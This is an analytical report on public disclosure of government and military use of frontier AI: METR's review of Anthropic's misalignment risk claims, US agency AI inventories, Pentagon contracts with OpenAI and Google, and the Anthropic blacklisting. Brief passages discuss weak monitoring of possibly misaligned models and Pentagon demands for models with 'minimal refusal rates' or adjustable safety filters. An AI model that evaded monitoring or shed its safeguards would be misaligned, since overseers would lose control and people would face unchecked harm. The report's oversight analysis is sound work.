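*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR published the review on 20 October, but the three reviewers had started before the new access arrangements and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet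 capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Jurkovic and colleagues' doubt came partly from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public report would have judged the monitoring more favorably and had no way to correct that view.

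Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers showed the company a draft and changed none of their conclusions afterwards. This counts in Anthropic's favour and makes the finding more credible, since the company had the chance to object.

Anthropic used its redaction rights much more heavily in November, after METR had gained deeper access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential material could help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. METR agreed in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),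 that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, but they know that some information was withheld. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether they mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published anything similar about what it withholds on its government customers.

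## What governments publish about their own use

Developers say little about their government customers, but US civilian agencies must publish a yearly list of the ways they use AI, called a use case inventory. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Outsiders learn about these agencies' use of AI mainly from a few policy documents and from what the Pentagon chooses to announce.

### The use case inventories

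President Trump created the inventories by executive order in December 2020, and Congress wrote them into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the detailed rules, mainly in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. Agencies must update their inventories at least once a year, send them to OMB and post a public version.

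M-25-21 has stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their likely effects, monitor them and, where appropriate, let people appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but must tell OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary of the waiver.

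A companion memorandum on buying AI, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), requires contracts to bar vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. It also encourages agencies to obtain documentation on how a product works and performs. Little of this reaches the public, and even the online collection of contract clauses and negotiated prices that OMB ordered is open only to the executive branch.

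OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 23 fields that can apply to any use, including its purpose, outputs, start date, vendor and data. Fully deployed high-impact uses have nine more, on testing, monitoring, appeals and other safeguards. There is no field for which model the system runs on.

### One entry, field by field

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) inventory entry *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes software that sorts tips the public sends online to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a DHS agency. DHS says staff were spending too much time reading and categorising tips by hand. According to the entry, a large language model writes a short English summary of each tip, whatever language the tip is in, and recommends a category from a fixed list. DHS expects this to help staff get to urgent tips sooner. DHS bought the system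 from Palantir, has used it since 2 May 2025 and confirms that it handles personal information.

The DHS entry contains far more than any developer has published about a government customer. But it does not name the model, referring only to "commercially available large language models", so it would still be accurate if Palantir switched to another developer's model. DHS also does not give the number of tips, the error rate or how often staff reject the recommended category.

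DHS rated the system "not high-impact", so the nine questions about safeguards do not apply. The rating is defensible because a person still reads the tips. But a tip the model miscategorizes might wait longer to be read, and nobody outside DHS can tell how often that happens.

DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* describes ELITE, a second Palantir system, which extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants for ICE's deportation officers. OMB presumes that this kind of use is high-impact, which would make it subject to stricter rules. DHS decided that ELITE was not high-impact, on the grounds that it only supplies addresses, which officers check before they act.

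Agencies across the government reached the same conclusion about 110 uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies the inventories at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that "principal basis" was an extremely narrow test. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. The test's wording matters especially for language models because most of them inform a person who then decides, so an agency can nearly always say that the model was not the principal basis.

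Agencies can also remove information from entries they have already published. DHS posted a revised inventory in July 2026, three months after OMB's deadline for putting safeguards in place. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the border agency had downgraded a tool for identifying travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. The revision also disclosed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, although DHS had listed the tool in January as not yet deployed.

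### The totals, and where frontier models appear

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the increase at 105% over the 1,757 reported for 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put it at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of just over 2,100. The two probably used different versions of the 2024 data.

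Both percentages are poor measures of how fast use grew. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but the agency told FedScoop that this reflected fuller reporting, not a major change in its use of AI. The total also includes projects that agencies have not yet started using or have dropped. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 were deployed or in trials, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

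Some entries name frontier models or their developers. GovExec found 102 uses of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 mentions of Claude, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. The administration has since ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, so the Claude entries may describe past use.

Other examples appear in *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, a register of the high-impact entries that name a vendor. The Drug Enforcement Administration was trying out an OpenAI chatbot that answers employees' policy questions. The Social Security Administration listed "Microsoft / OpenAI" as the vendor of a tool it already uses to help with the vocational part of disability claims.

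Agencies filled in the vendor field for only 115 of their 445 high-impact uses, and some of those entries don't name a vendor. The FBI gave the vendor of three licence plate readers as "AI Service Provider". ICE entered "Law Enforcement Sensitive" for several facial recognition tools. Searching the inventory for "OpenAI" or "Claude" therefore gives a minimum count of uses, which is probably well below the true number.

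The most common uses of frontier models may not get individual entries in the inventory. OMB lets agencies report 20 everyday uses of commercial AI together, including drafting documents, summarising long reports and writing code. OSHRC, a small agency that hears workplace safety disputes, answered yes or no to each use in its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025). For each yes, it gave the product and a range for the number of licences, such as 1–100. A senior OMB official said in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Each agency can report all the drafting those employees do in one line of the inventory.

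Agencies also leave required answers blank. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the information on safeguards that OMB requires. An agency might have tested a system without filling in the form, so the blanks don't prove that safeguards were missing.

### What the exemptions remove

OMB's rules let an agency withhold all or part of an entry from the public if freedom of information law would allow it, but OMB still receives the entry. Agencies may not withhold information to avoid embarrassment or hide wrongdoing. The Justice Department, which listed 315 entries for 2025, acknowledges that it withheld some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

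Agencies leave excluded uses out of the inventory, so OMB does not receive them either. The exclusion covers every use at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, as well as national security systems at any agency, meaning computer systems used for intelligence, military command or weapons. The safeguard rules have narrower exemptions.

| Where the AI is used | Entry sent to OMB | Entry published | High-impact safeguards apply |
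|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency, ordinary work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian agency, legally protected details | Yes | In part or not at all | Yes |
| Pentagon, outside national security systems | No | No | Yes, and waivers must be published |
| National security system at any agency | No | No | No |
| Intelligence agency | No | No | No |

The legal definition of a national security system leaves out routine office systems, such as payroll. Part of the Pentagon's AI should therefore come under the ordinary safeguards, even though no inventory lists it (third row).

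DHS discloses that ICE uses Palantir software to sort tip-line submissions. If the department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis used the software for the same purpose, DHS would not have to report it, even to OMB, because that office belongs to the intelligence community.

The Biden administration had partly filled this gap. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) required agencies to submit metrics on uses they did not have to list individually, including the Pentagon's. Those metrics could have shown readers how many uses there were without identifying them. The 2025 guidance has no such requirement. For uses withheld from the public, it calls only for agencies to publish how many have had safeguards waived.

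### Rules for national security uses

In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, a separate policy for uses outside the inventory, with a framework for managing the risks. The framework prohibited some uses, such as removing human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also required agencies to compile an annual inventory of their high-impact national security uses and send it to the president's national security adviser. The public would not have seen this list, but an overseer with a security clearance could have asked for it.

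In the Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, which focused on removing obstacles, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts. The Arms Control Association read the order as implying that the Pentagon would also reassess its own earlier restraints. The strategy does not seem to have created any new duty to record what the models were used for.

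The General Services Administration proposed a similar clause for civilian contracts in March 2026. The clause would license AI systems to the government for any lawful government purpose. Civilian agencies would still have to list their uses of these systems, because M-25-21 would continue to apply.

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 repealed Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". That phrase almost certainly covers the framework, including its prohibitions and inventory. In their place, President Trump ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems, due by 3 September, with "implementation and reporting requirements". The policy should follow the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate", so the officials who wrote it could have brought back an inventory. Trump's memorandum does not specify what agencies should report, who should receive the reports or whether the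 public should see them.

The memorandum is much more specific about suppliers. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. An agency head may make an exception for up to a year, but must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not ensure that anyone in the White House will also know what these companies' models are doing.

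Commentators disagreed about whether the administration had become more cautious. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw more caution than in 2025, when the administration had given AI companies a fairly free hand. The civil liberties group EPIC saw the opposite in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), and called the promises to respect constitutional rights and privacy "lip service". Both are partly right, since the memorandum tightens the government's control over its suppliers but repeals restrictions on the government itself. EPIC has the better case on disclosure. The memorandum promises "rigorous oversight" but, as Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) pointed out, doesn't specify who would carry it out.

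### What the Pentagon volunteers

The Pentagon publishes more about GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work, than about any of its other uses of frontier models. It opened the portal in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and planned to offer it to more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. By July 2026, the portal officially had about 1.7 million users, more than half of that group. But the Pentagon has not explained whether a "user" is someone who uses it every day or someone who logged in once.

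When ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal in August, the Pentagon said ChatGPT was for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling in travel forms. All the models on the portal are approved for sensitive but unclassified data. The user numbers are therefore good evidence that the Pentagon has adopted chatbots for office work, but they don't show whether or how it uses them for intelligence or targeting on classified networks.

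The Pentagon's account of its May 2026 agreements is even less detailed. It named the eight companies and the classified networks their products would run on, but described the purpose only in general terms, such as helping troops make better decisions. It did not publish the agreements or say which commands would use which model. The inventory requires civilian agencies to describe a system's outputs, data and vendor as well as its purpose.

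The Pentagon has been least forthcoming about testing. After it awarded contracts to OpenAI in June 2025 and to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July, reporters asked its AI office what it had done to establish that the models could be trusted for military work. An official replied that the department was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle" and would assess opportunities and risks during the prototype work. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the official declined to elaborate and would not say directly whether the department had placed any orders under the contracts.

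Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, called this a missed opportunity. He said he had talked publicly about testing when he held that job, without revealing anything sensitive, because he felt he owed it to people. His criticism is credible because he supports military AI and knows what an official in that position can safely disclose. Heidy Khlaaf, now at the AI Now Institute, argued that proper testing takes much longer than the Pentagon took to award the contracts. Khlaaf may well be right, but the official's answer is too vague to settle it, because the department could have given the same answer whether it had tested the models thoroughly or hardly at all.

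That exchange took place before the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, and its practice may have improved since. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 3 October 2026 to submit standard testing methods to the White House, for publication "where appropriate". However, the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Outsiders could learn from published methods how the department should test a model, but not the results of those tests.

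### Britain and France

Britain's nearest equivalent to the inventories is a set of algorithmic transparency records on the government's website. Departments must publish one for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that deals with the public directly. Each record names the tool's owner and supplier, and describes its risks and its effect on decisions. The template also covers technical details of the model, which OMB's does not. Departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the government had made them compulsory.

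The British records would reveal little about military or intelligence work even if every department complied. Departments can withhold information on national security grounds, and a model that summarises reports for officials may not count as influencing a decision about the public.

Britain has been more open about its agreements with developers. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July, and published the text of both. The OpenAI memorandum mentions defence and security among the areas where the government might use AI. Both memoranda are statements of intent with no legal force, so they are evidence of what ministers wanted to explore, but they don't establish that the Ministry of Defence uses either company's models.

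France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a French frontier developer, in January 2026. The agreement gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and services, and the ministry's AI agency oversees it. The ministry stressed that the models would run on French infrastructure, which would keep military data under national control. It did not publish the contract or a list of uses. French law requires public bodies to publish the main rules of algorithms they use to make decisions about individuals, with exceptions for defence and national security.

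## What the Pentagon contracts say

The Pentagon has not published its contracts with frontier developers, but The Intercept obtained some of the paperwork by suing. OpenAI also published several clauses to defend a deal that had angered many of its users. These texts are better evidence of what each side agreed to do than a press release, but the government blacked out much of the paperwork and OpenAI chose which clauses to quote.

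### The July 2025 agreements

The CDAO announced its contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025 and said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. The office's head, Doug Matty, mentioned warfighting, intelligence and business systems, areas that cover most of what the Pentagon does.

Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI's dated from a month earlier and covered office work and frontline operations, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). HigherGov, a site that compiles procurement records, lists the OpenAI contract's potential value as $1,999,999, one dollar more than at the start, and its end date as June 2027, moved from June 2026. The record may leave out later orders. Even so, the $200 million ceiling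 is a poor measure of how much work OpenAI did.

OpenAI's contract is an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type of deal the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. The procurement lawyer Tillipman (2026) writes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that Anthropic's was too. Ordinary federal contracts come with standard clauses and a legal process for settling disputes. An other transaction agreement has only the protections the two sides write into it, so the type of contract doesn't show what happens when they disagree. Poulson points out in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that these agreements are also exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending database.

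### What the lawsuit released

In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages it obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The pages cover all four agreements and some later amendments.

The agreements cover much more than access to a model. The Pentagon could give the companies test data for military uses, briefings on operational missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how well their models performed and what future ones might do. Google was due to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to run seminars on the responsible use of AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would take part in tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a simulated crisis.

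A developer could therefore learn a good deal about what the military wanted its models for. However, the contracts list only what the Pentagon might share, so they don't establish what it did share. Even a developer briefed on a planned mission might not know what analysts later asked the model to do.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models, so that new capabilities would not surprise the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest, and that the companies' forecasts so far had favoured speculative dangers that suited them. It makes sense for the Pentagon to ask developers, because they know most about what they are about to release. Khlaaf's objection would matter less if the Pentagon had shown that it also tests the models independently, but it declined to show this when reporters asked in 2025.

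Later amendments added to what the Pentagon was buying, but the government blacked out the descriptions of these additions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

The most important amendment is OpenAI's, dated 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks. It allows OpenAI engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run military operations. The government redacted all the text under the heading "System Oversight". It is unclear from the heading whether OpenAI oversees the Pentagon's use, the Pentagon oversees the system, or both.

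The Intercept found no such section in the papers from Google and xAI. This is only weak evidence that those companies have no oversight terms, because the government had not yet released their equivalent contracts for classified networks.

Even a signed contract doesn't show that a model is in use. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on 9 February that a custom ChatGPT was coming to the Pentagon's unclassified portal. Four months later, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) still reported the launch as upcoming, and ChatGPT did not join the portal until August.

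### "All lawful purposes"

OpenAI reached its classified agreement hours after the Pentagon announced that it would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The next day, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI listed three red lines: its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It also quoted two paragraphs of the contract, whose wording is considerably narrower than the red lines.

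The first sentence lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law, operational requirements", and established safety and oversight protocols. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026), who run a legal technology company, argue that the words after "purposes" add almost nothing. Lawful use must already follow applicable law, and the military can largely set its own requirements and protocols.

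Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that companies can restrict how the government uses their products, depending on the type of purchase and what the two sides negotiate. But the defense secretary's January 2026 strategy had ordered "any lawful use" terms and told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. The officials negotiating with OpenAI therefore had instructions to refuse most restrictions.

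The next sentence bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon wanted a model to choose targets for a group of drones without anyone approving each strike, the contract would forbid this only where some other rule already required human control of those drones. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgment, which isn't obviously the same as human control, and lets senior officials approve such weapons. If they approved the drones, it is hard to see what this clause would add.

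The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already require a human's approval "under the same authorities". Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, whom Howard and Versweyveld quote, summed up the contract as requiring the Pentagon to follow the law and its own policies, which it can change whenever it wants.

OpenAI disputes that last point. It says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would still have to meet the current standards if the rules were later relaxed. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote on X that "applicable law" was intended to mean the law at the time of signing.

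Howard and Versweyveld reply that courts normally read such phrases as referring to the law in force when someone acts. Their closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which the Supreme Court held that contracts requiring savings banks to follow "all applicable" statutes included statutes passed later. Parties can fix the law at a particular date with a "freezing clause", but OpenAI has not published one.

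The precedents are less decisive than Howard and Versweyveld suggest. They show that a contract cannot stop Congress from changing the law, but a contract can still contain what OpenAI needs, a promise that the Pentagon will keep to a stricter standard than some future law requires. The published text doesn't seem to contain such a promise. OpenAI's best support is a sentence that requires rigorous testing of weapons that use AI and cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. Howard and Versweyveld read this sentence as a description of existing policy, not a new obligation. A court might disagree, but even then the date would protect only the testing requirement. The question may already have practical consequences, because a revision of the directive fell due in September 2026.

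### Surveillance of Americans

The second paragraph that OpenAI published in February covers intelligence work. The Pentagon must handle "private information" in line with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with several intelligence laws and orders. It may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The contract also bars using the system for domestic law enforcement, except where the law permits the military to take part.

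According to Field's *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance*, OpenAI's spokesperson interpreted "unconstrained monitoring" as covering bulk analysis of Americans' data. Critics noticed that the paragraph might not cover data the government buys. Data brokers sell records of people's movements and web browsing, often collected by phone apps. In *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Fortune, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that the government can lawfully buy this data, and that analysing enough of it with AI could amount to mass surveillance.

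When someone on X asked Mulligan whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse such data on a large scale, she replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do this. She was wrong, at least in the Pentagon's view. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* cites a memo in which the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, said it did not think it needed a warrant to buy or use commercially available data. The mistake matters because OpenAI relied on existing law for much of the protection it promised.

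Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reported that, after the backlash, Altman asked Emil Michael at the Pentagon to rework the terms. On 2 March OpenAI published two more sentences of the terms. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this wording prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data it has bought.

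The additions are an improvement because they expressly cover bought data. How much they exclude depends on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". If an officer bought an American activist's location history and asked the model to map the activist's movements, that would look like deliberate tracking, and the contract should forbid it. But the Pentagon could buy location data to study foreigners, knowing that it would include many Americans, and call the collection of their data incidental. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) cites US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one user in a hundred was American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "deliberate" surveillance of them.

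Laperruque also asks whether searching data that the government already holds counts as surveillance. The government has long argued that only collecting the data counts. The second sentence makes that argument harder for the Pentagon because it also covers the "use" of bought data. But the published text defines neither "tracking" nor "monitoring", and the digital rights group EFF called terms like these "weasel words". Tillipman argues that without definitions, whether a use complies could depend on how an official describes its purpose, regardless of how it affects the people in the data.

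None of these limits protects foreigners abroad. According to Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026), OpenAI's leaders told staff that foreign surveillance had been the hardest part of the deal for them, but they seemed to accept that governments will spy on their adversaries.

It is also unclear whether the March sentences are in force. Axios reported that the two sides had agreed on them but not yet formally signed them. The contract document that The Intercept obtained is dated 27 February, so it does not show whether they took effect. OpenAI told The Intercept in September that its signed agreement reflects all three red lines, but did not provide the text.

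### Could OpenAI enforce the limits?

OpenAI's main defence is that it has protections beyond the contract's wording. It says the Pentagon can use its models only through the cloud and not on "edge" devices, which are computers at the point of use, such as aboard a drone. OpenAI runs its own safety stack, made up of the filters and monitors around a model, and says it has "full discretion" over that stack. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract. OpenAI argued that these arrangements made its red lines easier to enforce than those in Anthropic's earlier contract.

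This is a better argument than the one about frozen laws, because a filter can block a request immediately, while a contractor who complains about a breach may wait months or years for a decision. Tillipman, who is otherwise critical of the deal, thinks the safety stack may be its most meaningful protection.

She also identifies its main problem, which is that the published terms do not specify whether OpenAI's filters or the Pentagon's right to "all lawful purposes" prevails if the filters block something lawful. The January strategy suggests the Pentagon would object to the filters. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". This sounds more like bargaining power than a contractual right, and it could weaken if a competitor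 offered a similar model with fewer restrictions.

Restricting the models to the cloud protects less than OpenAI claims. It would keep them out of weapons that have to work without a connection, but a connected weapon could receive instructions from a model in a data centre. A model can also suggest targets without controlling a weapon, and OpenAI's published terms do not prohibit this when a human makes the decision.

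OpenAI's threat to end the contract is also weak, because the Pentagon would already have done whatever OpenAI objected to. OpenAI might also be unable to leave. According to Tillipman, The Washington Post reported that the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic withdrew it before the military had a replacement. A June 2026 White House rule bars companies from disabling or altering models the military relies on. If that rule also covers filters, OpenAI may no longer have full discretion over its safety stack.

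The released papers confirm one part of OpenAI's account, that its engineers can work inside military commands. But they describe these engineers as helping the government use the system. Any power to check on that use is probably in the redacted oversight section.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the deal "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an AI-first fighting force*. He was a competitor who had just lost the same customer, so the remark is not independent evidence. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept, in *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), that the surveillance terms were "no guardrail at all". Carson knows how military lawyers read such terms, but he co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic. Tillipman and Laperruque make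 more careful criticisms, which don't depend on assuming bad faith. They identify words the contract leaves undefined and decisions it leaves to the government.

Google appears to have accepted weaker terms in April 2026. It agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to reporting by The Information that Axios summarised in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes more of the reported contract. Unless humans have "appropriate" oversight and control, the system "should not be used" for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons, including choosing their targets. The contract gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. The mention of target selection goes further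 than anything OpenAI has published, but "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and someone still has to decide what oversight is appropriate. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the deal as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

The Pentagon has not released the terms of its May agreements, a lack of disclosure that Warren complained about in July. Comparisons between developers therefore rely on what OpenAI chose to quote and what reporters learned about Google, and there is almost nothing to compare for xAI.

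### The intelligence agencies

On 2 March OpenAI also said that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and has a history of collecting Americans' data in bulk, so this was probably the most substantial new limit. But OpenAI described the exclusion separately from the two sentences of new contract language, and nothing it has published shows that the exclusion is in the contract.

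Carson told The Intercept he did not believe the NSA exclusion was real, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work on the war in Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said a real exclusion would be written into the contract and only publishing the contract could settle the question. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place", which suggests that OpenAI saw the exclusion as temporary.

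OpenAI does not appear to have announced any agreement adding the intelligence agencies since then. That is only modest evidence that none exists, because its military work can be hard to see. When OpenAI announced the exclusion, it already had a contract with US Cyber Command, which runs military operations on computer networks and works closely with the NSA. HigherGov lists the contract as a one-year, $3.5 million agreement from October 2025 for "AI platform training". Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, so the contract did not contradict OpenAI's statement. Poulson found it through procurement data that the administration has been making harder for the public to search.

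The exclusion might also be easy to get around. Laperruque asks whether intelligence staff in a joint task force could use the system, or have colleagues elsewhere in the Pentagon run a request for them. OpenAI has not answered either question publicly.

### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

One of the documents released to The Intercept was a contract version labelled P00003. It required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's story, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the government changed its answer several times when the outlet asked before publication whether this was the final contract.

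A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that P00003 was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the government would provide the correct one, but gave no date.

OpenAI denied ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon had removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

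There are reasons to doubt this account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government both signed an agreement to an expanded P00003 on 6 February. The Pentagon's denial also covers only active contracts, so it would be true even if an earlier version had contained the phrase. But the signed document does not include the agreed text, and it could refer to a version without the phrase. An office handling hundreds of pages could also plausibly release the wrong draft by mistake. The Intercept has its own dispute with OpenAI, which it sued over copyright in 2024, but the government lawyer's conflicting statements don't depend on The Intercept's interpretation.

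OpenAI's explanation confirms that the Pentagon asked for models that would rarely refuse. It is unclear whether OpenAI agreed.

It is also unclear what "minimal" would have meant in practice. Khlaaf took it to mean a model with few or no safeguards. It could also mean something milder, since Anthropic advertised Claude Gov as refusing less with classified material. Reducing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily remove the separate filters around it. OpenAI said in February that it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models, but a model that refuses very little could still have some guardrails.

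The 27 February contract has a section with the same heading about "Mission Models", but the government redacted all the text under it. The corrected version of P00003 does not appear to have been released.

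## What the Anthropic lawsuits brought into the open

OpenAI's Pentagon paperwork became public because journalists sued for it, while Anthropic's came out through two lawsuits the company brought itself. Anthropic sued after the government declared it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. It has won one case and lost the other, and is still contesting the loss. The fullest account of the facts is Judge Rita Lin's 59-page ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

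### From negotiation to blacklisting

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Better models might resolve his objection to autonomous warfare, but not his objection to surveillance.

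Hegseth, who had ordered "any lawful use" terms in January, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, also attended, and the government has not disputed her account. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which treated Claude as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply it without the limits.

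Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and within days the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

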